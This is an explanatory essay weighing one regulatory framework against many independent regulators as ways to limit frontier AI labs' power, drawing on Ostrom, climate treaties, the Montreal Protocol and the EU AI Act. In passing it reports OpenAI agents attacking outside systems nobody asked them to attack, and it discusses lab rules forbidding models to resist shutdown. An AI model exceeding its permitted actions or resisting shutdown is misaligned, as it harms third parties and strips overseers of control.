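# Can one regulatory framework break the power of frontier AI labs, or do many independent regulators do it better?

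## What power frontier AI labs hold, and the two ways proposed to limit it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are few of them, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as the four biggest. Some people who want to limit these companies' power propose a single framework, with one set of rules under one final authority, so that no lab can pick a lenient regulator or ignore a weak one. Others propose polycentric governance, in which several decision-making bodies overlap and take account of one another, but each can act without the others' permission. They think a single framework takes too long to agree and leaves no backup if it fails. *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds AI prototypes and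 runs fellowships for technologists, makes this case. It argues that relying on one set of rules to break the labs' power repeats the mistake that the political economist Elinor Ostrom saw in waiting for a global climate treaty.

### Where the power comes from

The labs' most obvious source of power is money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic's computing deals over the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion. Few others could raise the cash for similar deals. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, the largest public offering in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A newcomer would also need people who know how to train frontier models, and the existing labs compete for them. In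 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, because those companies then take more interest in the practices.

Labs also know things about their models and security that outsiders can't look up. In November, Amodei voluntarily disclosed that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

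Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments rely on the AI companies they regulate for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. Governments also depend on the labs strategically. President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because, he argued, the United States must keep its lead over China. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A president who believes that will hesitate to restrain the companies that hold the lead.

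Political influence is harder to measure, but an episode from July 2026 illustrates it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told reporters on Capitol Hill that his company had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

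Finally, labs write the rules that their own models follow. Anthropic's published rules forbid its models to resist shutdown. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which it opened to six weeks of public comment in September, contains a similar prohibition. No legislature voted on either text. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the prohibition is the right rule for the models, but add that it doesn't settle who has the power to shut a model down or who is accountable if that person fails to act.

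### What the lab leaders said in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the construction of its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which he took as a warning to every lab. His plan had three steps:

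1. Each lab admits "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with the access of an employee, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

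Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that Altman also adopted the evaluators for OpenAI, and that Hassabis tied the essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body.

Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the leaders' position as an admission that the pace is too fast and that none of them can slow down alone. The labs' own staff had made the second point in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that OpenAI helped to word and that 1,386 employees have now signed. It describes every company and every country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow unilaterally. Amodei wrote that even a joint slowdown has a limit, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American labs gave up more than their lead over China.

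The claim that a lab "cannot slow down alone" is open to question. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go first without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose the campaign as a bid for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Days later, Altman said that labs need neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption to begin, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Then on 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off the first training stage of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called that substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American labs. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, so it lost somewhat less progress than the length of the delay suggests.

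A lab can therefore slow down alone, at least for weeks. It cannot slow the others, which is how Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves describe the problem when they discuss it at length. An outside authority is supposed to spread the burden of restraint over all the competitors, including those who would never volunteer.

Some critics object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to pace, and asks why the industry should police itself at all.

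### Who can overrule Anthropic's management

Anthropic's share filing of 26 October 2026 contains the company's own answer to the question of who may restrain it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported in Fortune that the filing creates five classes of common stock, of which only one is for sale. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* set out what each class does:

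| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, through a single share |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

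Amodei shares control of the founders' 50.1% with the other founders. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the LLC casts its share. If there is no majority, the founders' share generally follows the split among Class A holders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* also reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' share without paying for it. The trust keeps its appointment rights even then.

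Anthropic designed the trust to weigh the public's interest against the shareholders'. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. But the trust acts only through the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, and it does not run the business day to day. Its control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement to have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The structure shields the lab from investors who want it to move faster, but it gives no public authority a vote.

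### Why AI may favour the centre

The technology itself may cause some of this concentration. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the people on the spot have the necessary knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether that argument still holds once AI can record such knowledge and process it in bulk.

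Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafes in a chain. Either headquarters owns both cafes or each manager owns her own. Ownership matters because it affects how hard people work at improvements that no contract can specify. A manager who owns her cafe has something to fall back on if she quarrels with headquarters, so she invests more in it. A headquarters that owns both can coordinate them and make everybody's effort pay better. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on effort, and let α be the share of her ordinary return that a manager could earn without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more in total when

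λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could earn a fifth of her return alone, central ownership is better when coordination raises returns by more than 60%. Hayek's case arises when the manager cannot pass her knowledge on. Headquarters then owns ovens it cannot use well without her, the gains from coordination disappear, and local ownership is better.

A centre can also have the knowledge and be unable to digest it. With N identical cafes, of which headquarters can handle only K at a time, the condition becomes

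λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafes and the same α of one fifth, if headquarters can handle 25 cafes, the result guarantees that central ownership is better only when λ is above about 4.8. If headquarters can handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. The two economists think AI affects both points, because it turns unwritten know-how into data that can be transferred and it raises K.

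Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list conditions under which control stays dispersed. People on the spot still have an advantage in rare cases with little data, and local decision-makers do better where sending a signal to the centre and back would take too long. Even contracts between machines can't cover everything, so separate AI systems may need the right to act on events that nobody foresaw. People may want a human judge or pilot, and the law can forbid centralisation that would be efficient. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

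The model measures economic output, so it gives no reason to think that concentrated control is safe, and its creators warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation. But the model does affect the case for many regulators. The Cosmos Institute wants oncologists to govern AI in cancer medicine because using the tools gives them relevant knowledge that a central regulator cannot have. This argument, which is close to Hayek's, is weaker if AI makes the oncologists' knowledge easy to copy. The argument from redundancy still holds, because when several bodies check the same conduct, one can catch what another misses, regardless of who holds the knowledge.

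### Limits on conduct and limits on size

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's list of laws that can hold back centralisation includes merger control, the forced separation of businesses, and duties to let customers move their data or connect rival products. These are structural remedies, which disperse market power. Conduct limits restrict what a lab may do but leave the market as it is. The five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November all concern conduct. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development.

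Conduct rules can even work against dispersal. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy obligations cost an established lab little but may put a young competitor out of business. Anthropic's draft federal framework of June 2026 partly addresses this objection. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would bind only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt start-ups but still cover a challenger big enough to threaten the leaders.

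Neither camp offers much on the structural side. The Cosmos Institute concedes that no number of independent bodies can undo the concentration of frontier development in a handful of labs. So a demand to "break" their power has to mean something other than breaking them up, and four tests make it concrete:

1. Someone outside the lab can stop a release or a training run.
2. Outsiders can get information without the lab's consent.
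3. Someone other than the lab writes the rules.
4. The limit survives if the lab moves or if one authority gives way.

A lab could meet all of these and still be enormous, and a government could split a lab in two and still be unable to stop either half.

In 2026, the United States government restricted access to finished models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials found similar capabilities in it, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore understate the government's power when they write that an outsider at most labs can only ask, warn or publish. These restrictions did not extend to training, and the postponed training run in November was Anthropic's own decision. Amodei now proposes that regulators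 should have the power to block training as well. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", so granting that power on paper would be weak evidence that regulators could stop a training run.

Outsiders' access to information about a lab still depends largely on the lab's consent. Embedded evaluators enter at the lab's invitation, and according to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The evaluators may do honest work under those terms, but they do not meet the test until a law, or some other power the lab cannot revoke, gives them access.

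As for who writes the rules, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Anthropic has drafted a federal framework and a set of legislative principles. A company can propose a law without failing the test if someone else can rewrite the draft and pass it over the company's objection.

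The two camps disagree most directly about how to make a stop last. A stop that rests on one government's export controls lasts only as long as that government wants it to. One camp would make the authority wider and stronger, so that a lab can't move out of its reach. The other would add more authorities to back up the first.

### Three things called a single framework

A "single framework" could mean at least three arrangements. The widest is a world treaty, the natural end point of the international effort that the labs' employees asked for in July. The second is the law of a bloc, such as the European Union's AI Act. The narrowest is a national law that displaces local ones (preemption). Such a law can set a ceiling, which bars states or provinces from setting stricter rules, or a floor, which overrides only weaker ones. Altman says he would welcome a federal framework with consistent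 requirements for the whole industry, which could mean a ceiling or a floor.

An objection to one kind of single framework may not apply to the others. The objection that agreement takes decades applies to a treaty among rivals but has little force against a law that a parliament has already passed. A lab can escape a national law by moving abroad more easily than it can escape a treaty that every major country has joined. The worry about losing stricter local rules applies to a framework that limits how strict those rules can be, whereas a treaty that sets minimum standards can leave them in place. Whether a framework counts as single also depends on where a company operates, since the AI Act is one framework for a company that sells only in Europe but one of several regulators' laws for OpenAI.

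### What "polycentric" means

The political economists Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren brought the term "polycentric" into the study of government in their 1961 article, *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. They called a metropolitan area polycentric when it had many centres of decision that were formally independent of one another. American reformers of the time considered this arrangement chaotic and wanted a single metropolitan government to replace the dozens of cities, counties and special districts in big urban areas. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren argued that different public services work best at different scales, so one giant government would be too large for some tasks and too remote from the people who use the services.

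For Ostrom and his co-writers, formally independent governments did not necessarily make up a working system. Whether they did was a question of fact in each case. It depended on whether the governments took each other into account when they competed, made contracts and cooperated, and had some central mechanism for resolving conflicts. The city of Lakewood in California, for example, kept its own council but bought many of its services from Los Angeles County by contract. Without such links, governance is fragmented, and bodies duplicate or contradict one another with nobody to settle the matter.

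Polycentric governance can therefore include a strong centre, so long as the centre does not hold all the authority. The Cosmos Institute models its proposal on the irrigators of Valencia, whose local associations divide each canal's water while a tribunal above them resolves disputes between communities. For AI, it imagines a medical licensing body that refuses to certify practices built on unsafe tools, and a malpractice insurer that bases its premiums on whether clinicians follow the profession's norms. The insurer acts on its own authority but adjusts to the profession's decisions, which is the kind of link the 1961 definition requires.

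All these bodies deal with a model only after a lab has built it. A hospital or an insurer can make a product harder to sell, but it cannot halt a training run. Even the Cosmos Institute, which advocates many centres of oversight, accepts this limit and leaves the security of model weights (the files that hold a trained model) and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to a higher authority, either states or agreements between them.

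## The climate comparison: what waiting for agreement costs

Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people manage a shared forest, fishery or irrigation canal, often without a government or private owner in charge. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Ostrom (2009) applied that work to greenhouse gases. She argued against waiting for a climate treaty, and the Cosmos Institute now applies that argument to AI.

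### Ostrom's argument

Ostrom began with the theory she wanted to replace, which holds that each person, firm and country does best by leaving climate protection to others, because a stable climate benefits even those who do nothing to protect it. Economists usually model this as a game in which all the players know the payoffs, choose at the same time, cannot talk to one another and have no outside authority to enforce promises. If they play once, or a fixed number of times, the model predicts that no one will cooperate unless an outside authority imposes enforceable rules. Because the atmosphere is global, many analysts concluded that this authority had to be global too.

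Ostrom thought this prediction failed too often to be a good guide. In a review of field studies and laboratory experiments, she and her colleagues found plenty of free riding but also surprisingly many people who cooperated. People cooperated more when they could communicate, had reliable information about costs and benefits, cared about their reputations and could check whether others kept their word. In one study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, regular monitoring by the group itself was more reliably associated with a healthy forest than the group's social ties, dependence on the forest or formal organisation. The association may also arise because people take more trouble to guard a forest that is in good condition.

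She next pointed out that governments had failed for decades to agree on cuts that were efficient, fair and enforceable. If every smaller effort waits for them to agree, emissions continue and nobody learns which policies work, because nobody has tried them. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the UN Environment Programme's latest report found that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

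Ostrom also doubted that a global deal would work without local effort. Emissions come from what millions of households and firms do every day, and a government that signs a treaty still has to get them to change. She held that people comply mostly when they trust others to do the same, and it is hard to trust strangers on the other side of the world. Those who fear being "suckers" put their effort into looking compliant. Her example was the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries buy credits for emission cuts in poorer ones under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Some manufacturers produced a greenhouse gas called HFC-23 just to sell credits for destroying it. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for reductions that would have cost about €100 million to make directly.

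Smaller units have two advantages in her account. Their members can watch one another, and some of the benefits stay local. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating, and a city that cuts traffic gets cleaner air, whatever other countries do. In 2008, Sacramento's electricity utility tried a cheap form of mutual observation by sending 35,000 randomly selected customers a statement that compared their energy use with their neighbours'. After six months, they had reduced their use by 2% more than customers who got the ordinary statement.

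Ostrom did not reject a treaty. She agreed that no country could solve the problem alone, and she blamed many of the existing troubles on the lack of effective international policy. She also listed the weaknesses of local action: polluters may move to places with laxer rules, inconsistent rules discourage investment in clean technology, some governments free ride, and unqualified certifiers approve projects that achieve little. She argued that governments and citizens should act at several levels at once, including the global one, and should not wait for a global agreement before acting at the lower levels.

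### How a need for consent delays and dilutes

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so any state whose participation matters can hold up the rest. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew lessons for AI from the history of international agreements and found that new global institutions are often slow to set up. Countries negotiated the Kyoto Protocol for three years and took another eight to bring it into force. One clause contributed a lot to the eight-year wait, because it required ratification by industrial countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which took until late 2004 to decide.

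Trade talks can take much longer when more countries join. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The number of parties can't explain all of the difference, because the Uruguay Round also covered new subjects such as services and patents. But the round also created the World Trade Organization. Cihon and colleagues point out that its rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of a conflict with them.

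Negotiators who don't want to wait can settle for weaker terms. An agreement tends to get weaker as more parties have to accept it, which is called the breadth-depth trade-off. Suppose three countries with equal emissions are willing to cut them by 10%, 30% and 50%. A treaty that sets one target and needs all three signatures can require only 10%, which removes a tenth of their combined emissions. If the two keener countries sign a separate treaty at 30%, they remove a fifth of the total even if the third does nothing. The smaller treaty is better for the climate unless a lot of polluting industry moves to the third country.

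Another way out is to let each country promise whatever it is willing to do. In the example, this would remove 30% of emissions if all three kept their promises. The 2015 Paris Agreement takes this approach, letting countries set their own targets and review one another's progress, with few legal obligations. Cihon and colleagues explain that the negotiators chose this "pledge and review" design because they expected trouble in the US Senate, and an agreement with few binding duties allowed the president to join without the Senate's approval. All the other parties therefore got a weaker agreement so that the United States could take part, but the United States has since left twice.

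The trade-off arose again in November 2026 at COP31, the annual UN climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey. The conference decides by consensus, and it ended without an overall political agreement. European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked any language on fossil fuels and a larger majority that refused to accept a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels, although many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its flaws. Whoever was at fault, the majority chose no agreement over a weak one that everyone would have signed.

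Countries still agreed on 36 agenda items, including climate finance and adaptation, according to the conference presidency's count cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The collapse strengthened calls to drop the consensus rule. How countries make decisions was itself on the Antalya agenda, but Chatterjee and Kung report that they failed to reach consensus on it and postponed it to the next conference.

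### The same lesson applied to AI

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security, the law professor Simon Chesterman gives three reasons why so much talk about governing AI has led to so little action. Companies have taken over the research that universities used to lead, most governments fear that strict rules would drive innovation abroad, and the world handles shared problems badly, with the climate crisis as the prime example. The tragedy of his title is that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. His essay also mentions an agreement that was broad but not binding, the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted unanimously.

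But Chesterman reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the Cosmos Institute's. He proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, which would share the benefits of AI with countries that promise not to turn it into a weapon. He acknowledges three obstacles. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither. International organisations also leave little room for private companies, which dominate AI. And governments negotiated the nuclear agency when people still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas Chesterman, who wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, saw no comparable demonstration of what AI can destroy. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were far milder than those bombings, but they helped persuade the heads of the labs to ask for coordination.

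Two people who agree that climate diplomacy failed can still disagree about whether to build a better global body for AI or stop depending on one. Cihon and colleagues don't firmly favour either option. They think a central institution would have more political power and would spare poorer states and civil society the expense of sending people to every forum. They also think it would be slow to create, and that a badly designed one could block better efforts for years. In 2020 they advised watching whether the many existing bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate and whether they fill the gaps, then using the results to decide whether to centralise further.

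The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are the closest thing AI already has to climate negotiations. Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In its statement *UN* (2025), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty that more than 120 countries support.

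On 21 November 2026 the parties to the convention agreed to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). They gave themselves until 2028 and left open whether the rules will be binding. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the outcome less favorably, as a softened agreement to keep talking. It explains that any one country can block a deal under consensus, so whatever passes is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator.

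Majority voting would have sped this up. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, voted 166 to 3 to hold its own meeting on these weapons. A majority could also write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s. But Russia and the United States, whose armies are among those that matter most, could decline to join it. Cihon and colleagues warn that the obstacle in such cases may be geopolitical, in which case a different institution won't remove it. This should worry both camps, since many independent regulators have no more power over a foreign army than one does.

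### A few labs instead of millions of emitters

One of Ostrom's reasons for local action on climate change was that a distant authority can't reach everyone whose behaviour has to change. Climate change has millions of contributors, including drivers and homeowners. But four companies lead the development of frontier AI, and a regulator could keep staff in all their offices, so her reason is much weaker when applied to training frontier models. It still applies to the millions of people who use the models.

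The small number also makes voluntary cooperation more plausible than the conventional theory predicts. The heads of the labs can talk to one another, care about their reputations and expect to keep dealing with one another for years. Three of them endorsed Amodei's plan for a slowdown within hours. But they don't yet have monitoring that a rival would trust. Ostrom found that most long-lived systems for sharing a resource choose some of their own monitors, who are users or answer to them. An evaluator whom one lab invites and pays answers mainly to that lab, so its competitors have less reason to believe a favourable report.

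An AI treaty would also need few signatories. One between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, while a climate treaty between them would leave out more than half of the world's emissions. But those two signatures are the hardest to get. Cihon and colleagues note that talks about a new technology tend to go badly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both conditions hold for AI.

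The biggest difference is that a single framework doesn't always need everyone's consent. A treaty does, but a law needs only a majority. An EU regulation usually needs the support of the European Parliament and of 15 of the 27 member states, together containing 65% of the EU's population. The AI Act took a little over three years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, compared with eleven for Kyoto. Federal laws in the United States are harder to pass, because most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators and the House, plus the president's signature, but one reluctant state still can't block them. Winning a majority also requires concessions, though, and AI can change a lot in three years.

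Ostrom was optimistic about local climate action partly because it benefits those who take it, for example through lower heating bills. Local action on the use of AI also has this advantage, since a hospital that rejects an unsafe diagnostic tool protects its own patients. Training AI is a harder case than climate because local action benefits those who take it much less. A country that stops a dangerous training run gives up the income and strategic advantage by itself, while the whole world shares the gain in safety, which creates a free-rider problem.

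### The Montreal Protocol, a global framework that worked

The Montreal Protocol shows that a global framework can succeed. Governments adopted it in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and it took effect in January 1989. It began with about two dozen signatories and a plan to halve the use of CFCs. It now includes every member of the United Nations, and its members have phased out CFCs almost completely. Cihon and colleagues count it and the trade regime among the agreements that grew both broader and deeper over time.

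Several features made this possible. A small number of chemical companies, with DuPont the largest, made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whose output to measure. Members of the treaty also agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and later to stop importing certain products that contained them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, so joining was cheaper. Industry also had substitutes, which the big producers could sell to their old customers once the law had phased out CFCs. Poorer countries got extra time and, from the early 1990s, money to help them switch.

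The Protocol also weakened the veto. If members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member without a new round of ratification. Each country had to consent to the treaty once, but after that it couldn't block faster cuts on its own, as it can block decisions at climate conferences.

Frontier AI clearly resembles the ozone case in having few producers. Trade measures are also available, up to a point. Advanced chips come from very few suppliers, and a group of countries could refuse chips or customers to labs that reject its rules, much as some economists want "climate clubs" to penalise imports from countries that don't cut emissions. Chesterman notes that the United States already restricts China's access to such chips. But it does this to stay ahead, and has not offered to lift the restrictions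 if China accepts safety rules. The ozone measures also worked because the largest producers and markets were inside the treaty from the beginning. An AI agreement that left out either the United States or China would exclude one of the largest producers, and its threats would be much weaker.

The comparison fails on substitutes. A company that had to give up CFCs could sell another coolant for the same refrigerators, but a lab that has to give up training a more capable model has no other product that does the same work. If the limit also applies to its competitors, the lab at least doesn't lose customers to a better model, which is why the heads of the labs ask for joint limits. But all the labs would still give up profits that the chemical industry never had to, so they have more reason to resist or evade the rules.

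The ozone case also shows a risk of having many separate bodies. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the family of gases that includes HFC-23, don't destroy ozone, so the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to use them in place of CFCs, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. One treaty dealt with ozone and another with climate, and no body above them had the authority to settle the conflict. Countries didn't agree to cut HFCs until the Kigali Amendment of 2016 (Cihon and colleagues date it to 2015), almost thirty years after the Protocol, and the cuts phase in slowly. AI regulators could conflict in the same way. A privacy authority might order a lab to delete conversation records that a safety authority needs to investigate an accident, and somebody would have to decide between them.

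### Whether local climate action did better

When Ostrom wrote, most of the evidence for local action consisted of targets. Ten north-eastern US states had set up a joint carbon market, in which power plants buy permits to emit, and aimed to cut the sector's emissions by 10% by 2018. California had passed a law to cut its emissions by 25% by 2020. A group of large cities had pledged to match or beat the Kyoto targets. Ostrom also reported that the European countries in the Kyoto Protocol had brought their carbon dioxide emissions to 2% below the 1990 level by 2005. But Europe's carbon market opened only in 2005, so it can't have contributed much to that fall. She admitted that analysts who looked closely at some local governments' claims doubted them.

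Better measurements came later, when *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and carbon markets, including Europe's market and several regional ones. At least 17 of the 21 reduced emissions, by 5% to 21% compared with what would otherwise have happened. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowered the range to 4% to 15%. Governments achieved these reductions without waiting for a global carbon price. City pledges are harder to assess, because a city's emissions also fall when the national grid becomes cleaner, with or without a pledge.

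Global greenhouse gas emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026) reports that 40 countries cut their fossil emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while their economies grew, up from 22 in the decade before. For 2026, Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4% in fossil carbon dioxide, to 38.2 billion tonnes. About half of that fall is due to the war in Iran and the resulting oil shock, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a small rise. Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

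None of this is close to enough. Carbon Brief reports that the UN's most favourable remaining path, on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C, requires emissions to fall from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Countries' current pledges would cut them by 5 to 8% and 11 to 15% by those years. Warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 under present policies, or 2.6°C if countries fully deliver their pledges. The outlook is worse than a year ago, partly because the United States has formally withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in the UN's latest figures, but mostly because its analysts removed the American pledge.

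Both camps can claim credit for the slowdown. It began around the time of the Paris Agreement, a single treaty that lets each country set its own target. China accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles, which suggests that one large national government and cheaper technology did more than thousands of cities. No one can know what would have happened if cities, states and regions had waited for a strong treaty, but COP31 gives little reason to think one would have arrived by now. Ostrom was right that acting early beat waiting, even if the result has fallen far short of what is needed.

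Partial success helps in climate policy because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm wherever it comes from. If ten American states cut their emissions and the other forty do nothing, the world still warms a little less. Some of the harm from AI adds up in the same way, so each hospital that turns down an unsafe tool prevents a little of it. But a model that can attack computer systems across the world is dangerous even if only one lab builds it. If three of the four leading labs accept a limit and the fourth refuses, the three may delay the accident that the limit was supposed to prevent, but the fourth can still cause it.

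## What one regulator can do to a lab: the European Union's AI Act

A law can bind the fourth lab without its agreement, at least where the law applies. This is the main appeal of a single authority to people worried about a race.

A single authority also makes better use of scarce experts. Cihon and colleagues point out that when many bodies oversee AI, each has to hire its own machine learning specialists, who are in high demand. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. According to Agence Europe, it had 140 staff before its main powers took effect in August 2026, and 40 of them worked on AI safety. If those 40 were divided among the EU's 27 member states, most countries would get one person.

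National authorities, rather than a single EU regulator, enforce the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that this fragmentation has slowed enforcement, and that some of the authorities have been criticized for thin resources and inconsistent decisions. A lab that deals with one regulator answers one set of questions, and it can't use a lenient decision in one country to argue for leniency in the next. A single EU regulator is also harder to threaten, because a lab would lose little by leaving Belgium but would give up a market of about 450 million people by leaving the EU.

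The EU has something close to a single regulator for the biggest models. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models and fines them itself, though national authorities still enforce many of the AI Act's rules on particular uses of AI.

### Which models the Act covers

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Every company that puts one on the EU market must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the Commission can exempt models above that threshold and add models below it. The French consultancy inno3 counts about a dozen suppliers worldwide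 with models above the threshold, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

Article 55 contains most of the heavier duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including through organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
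- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

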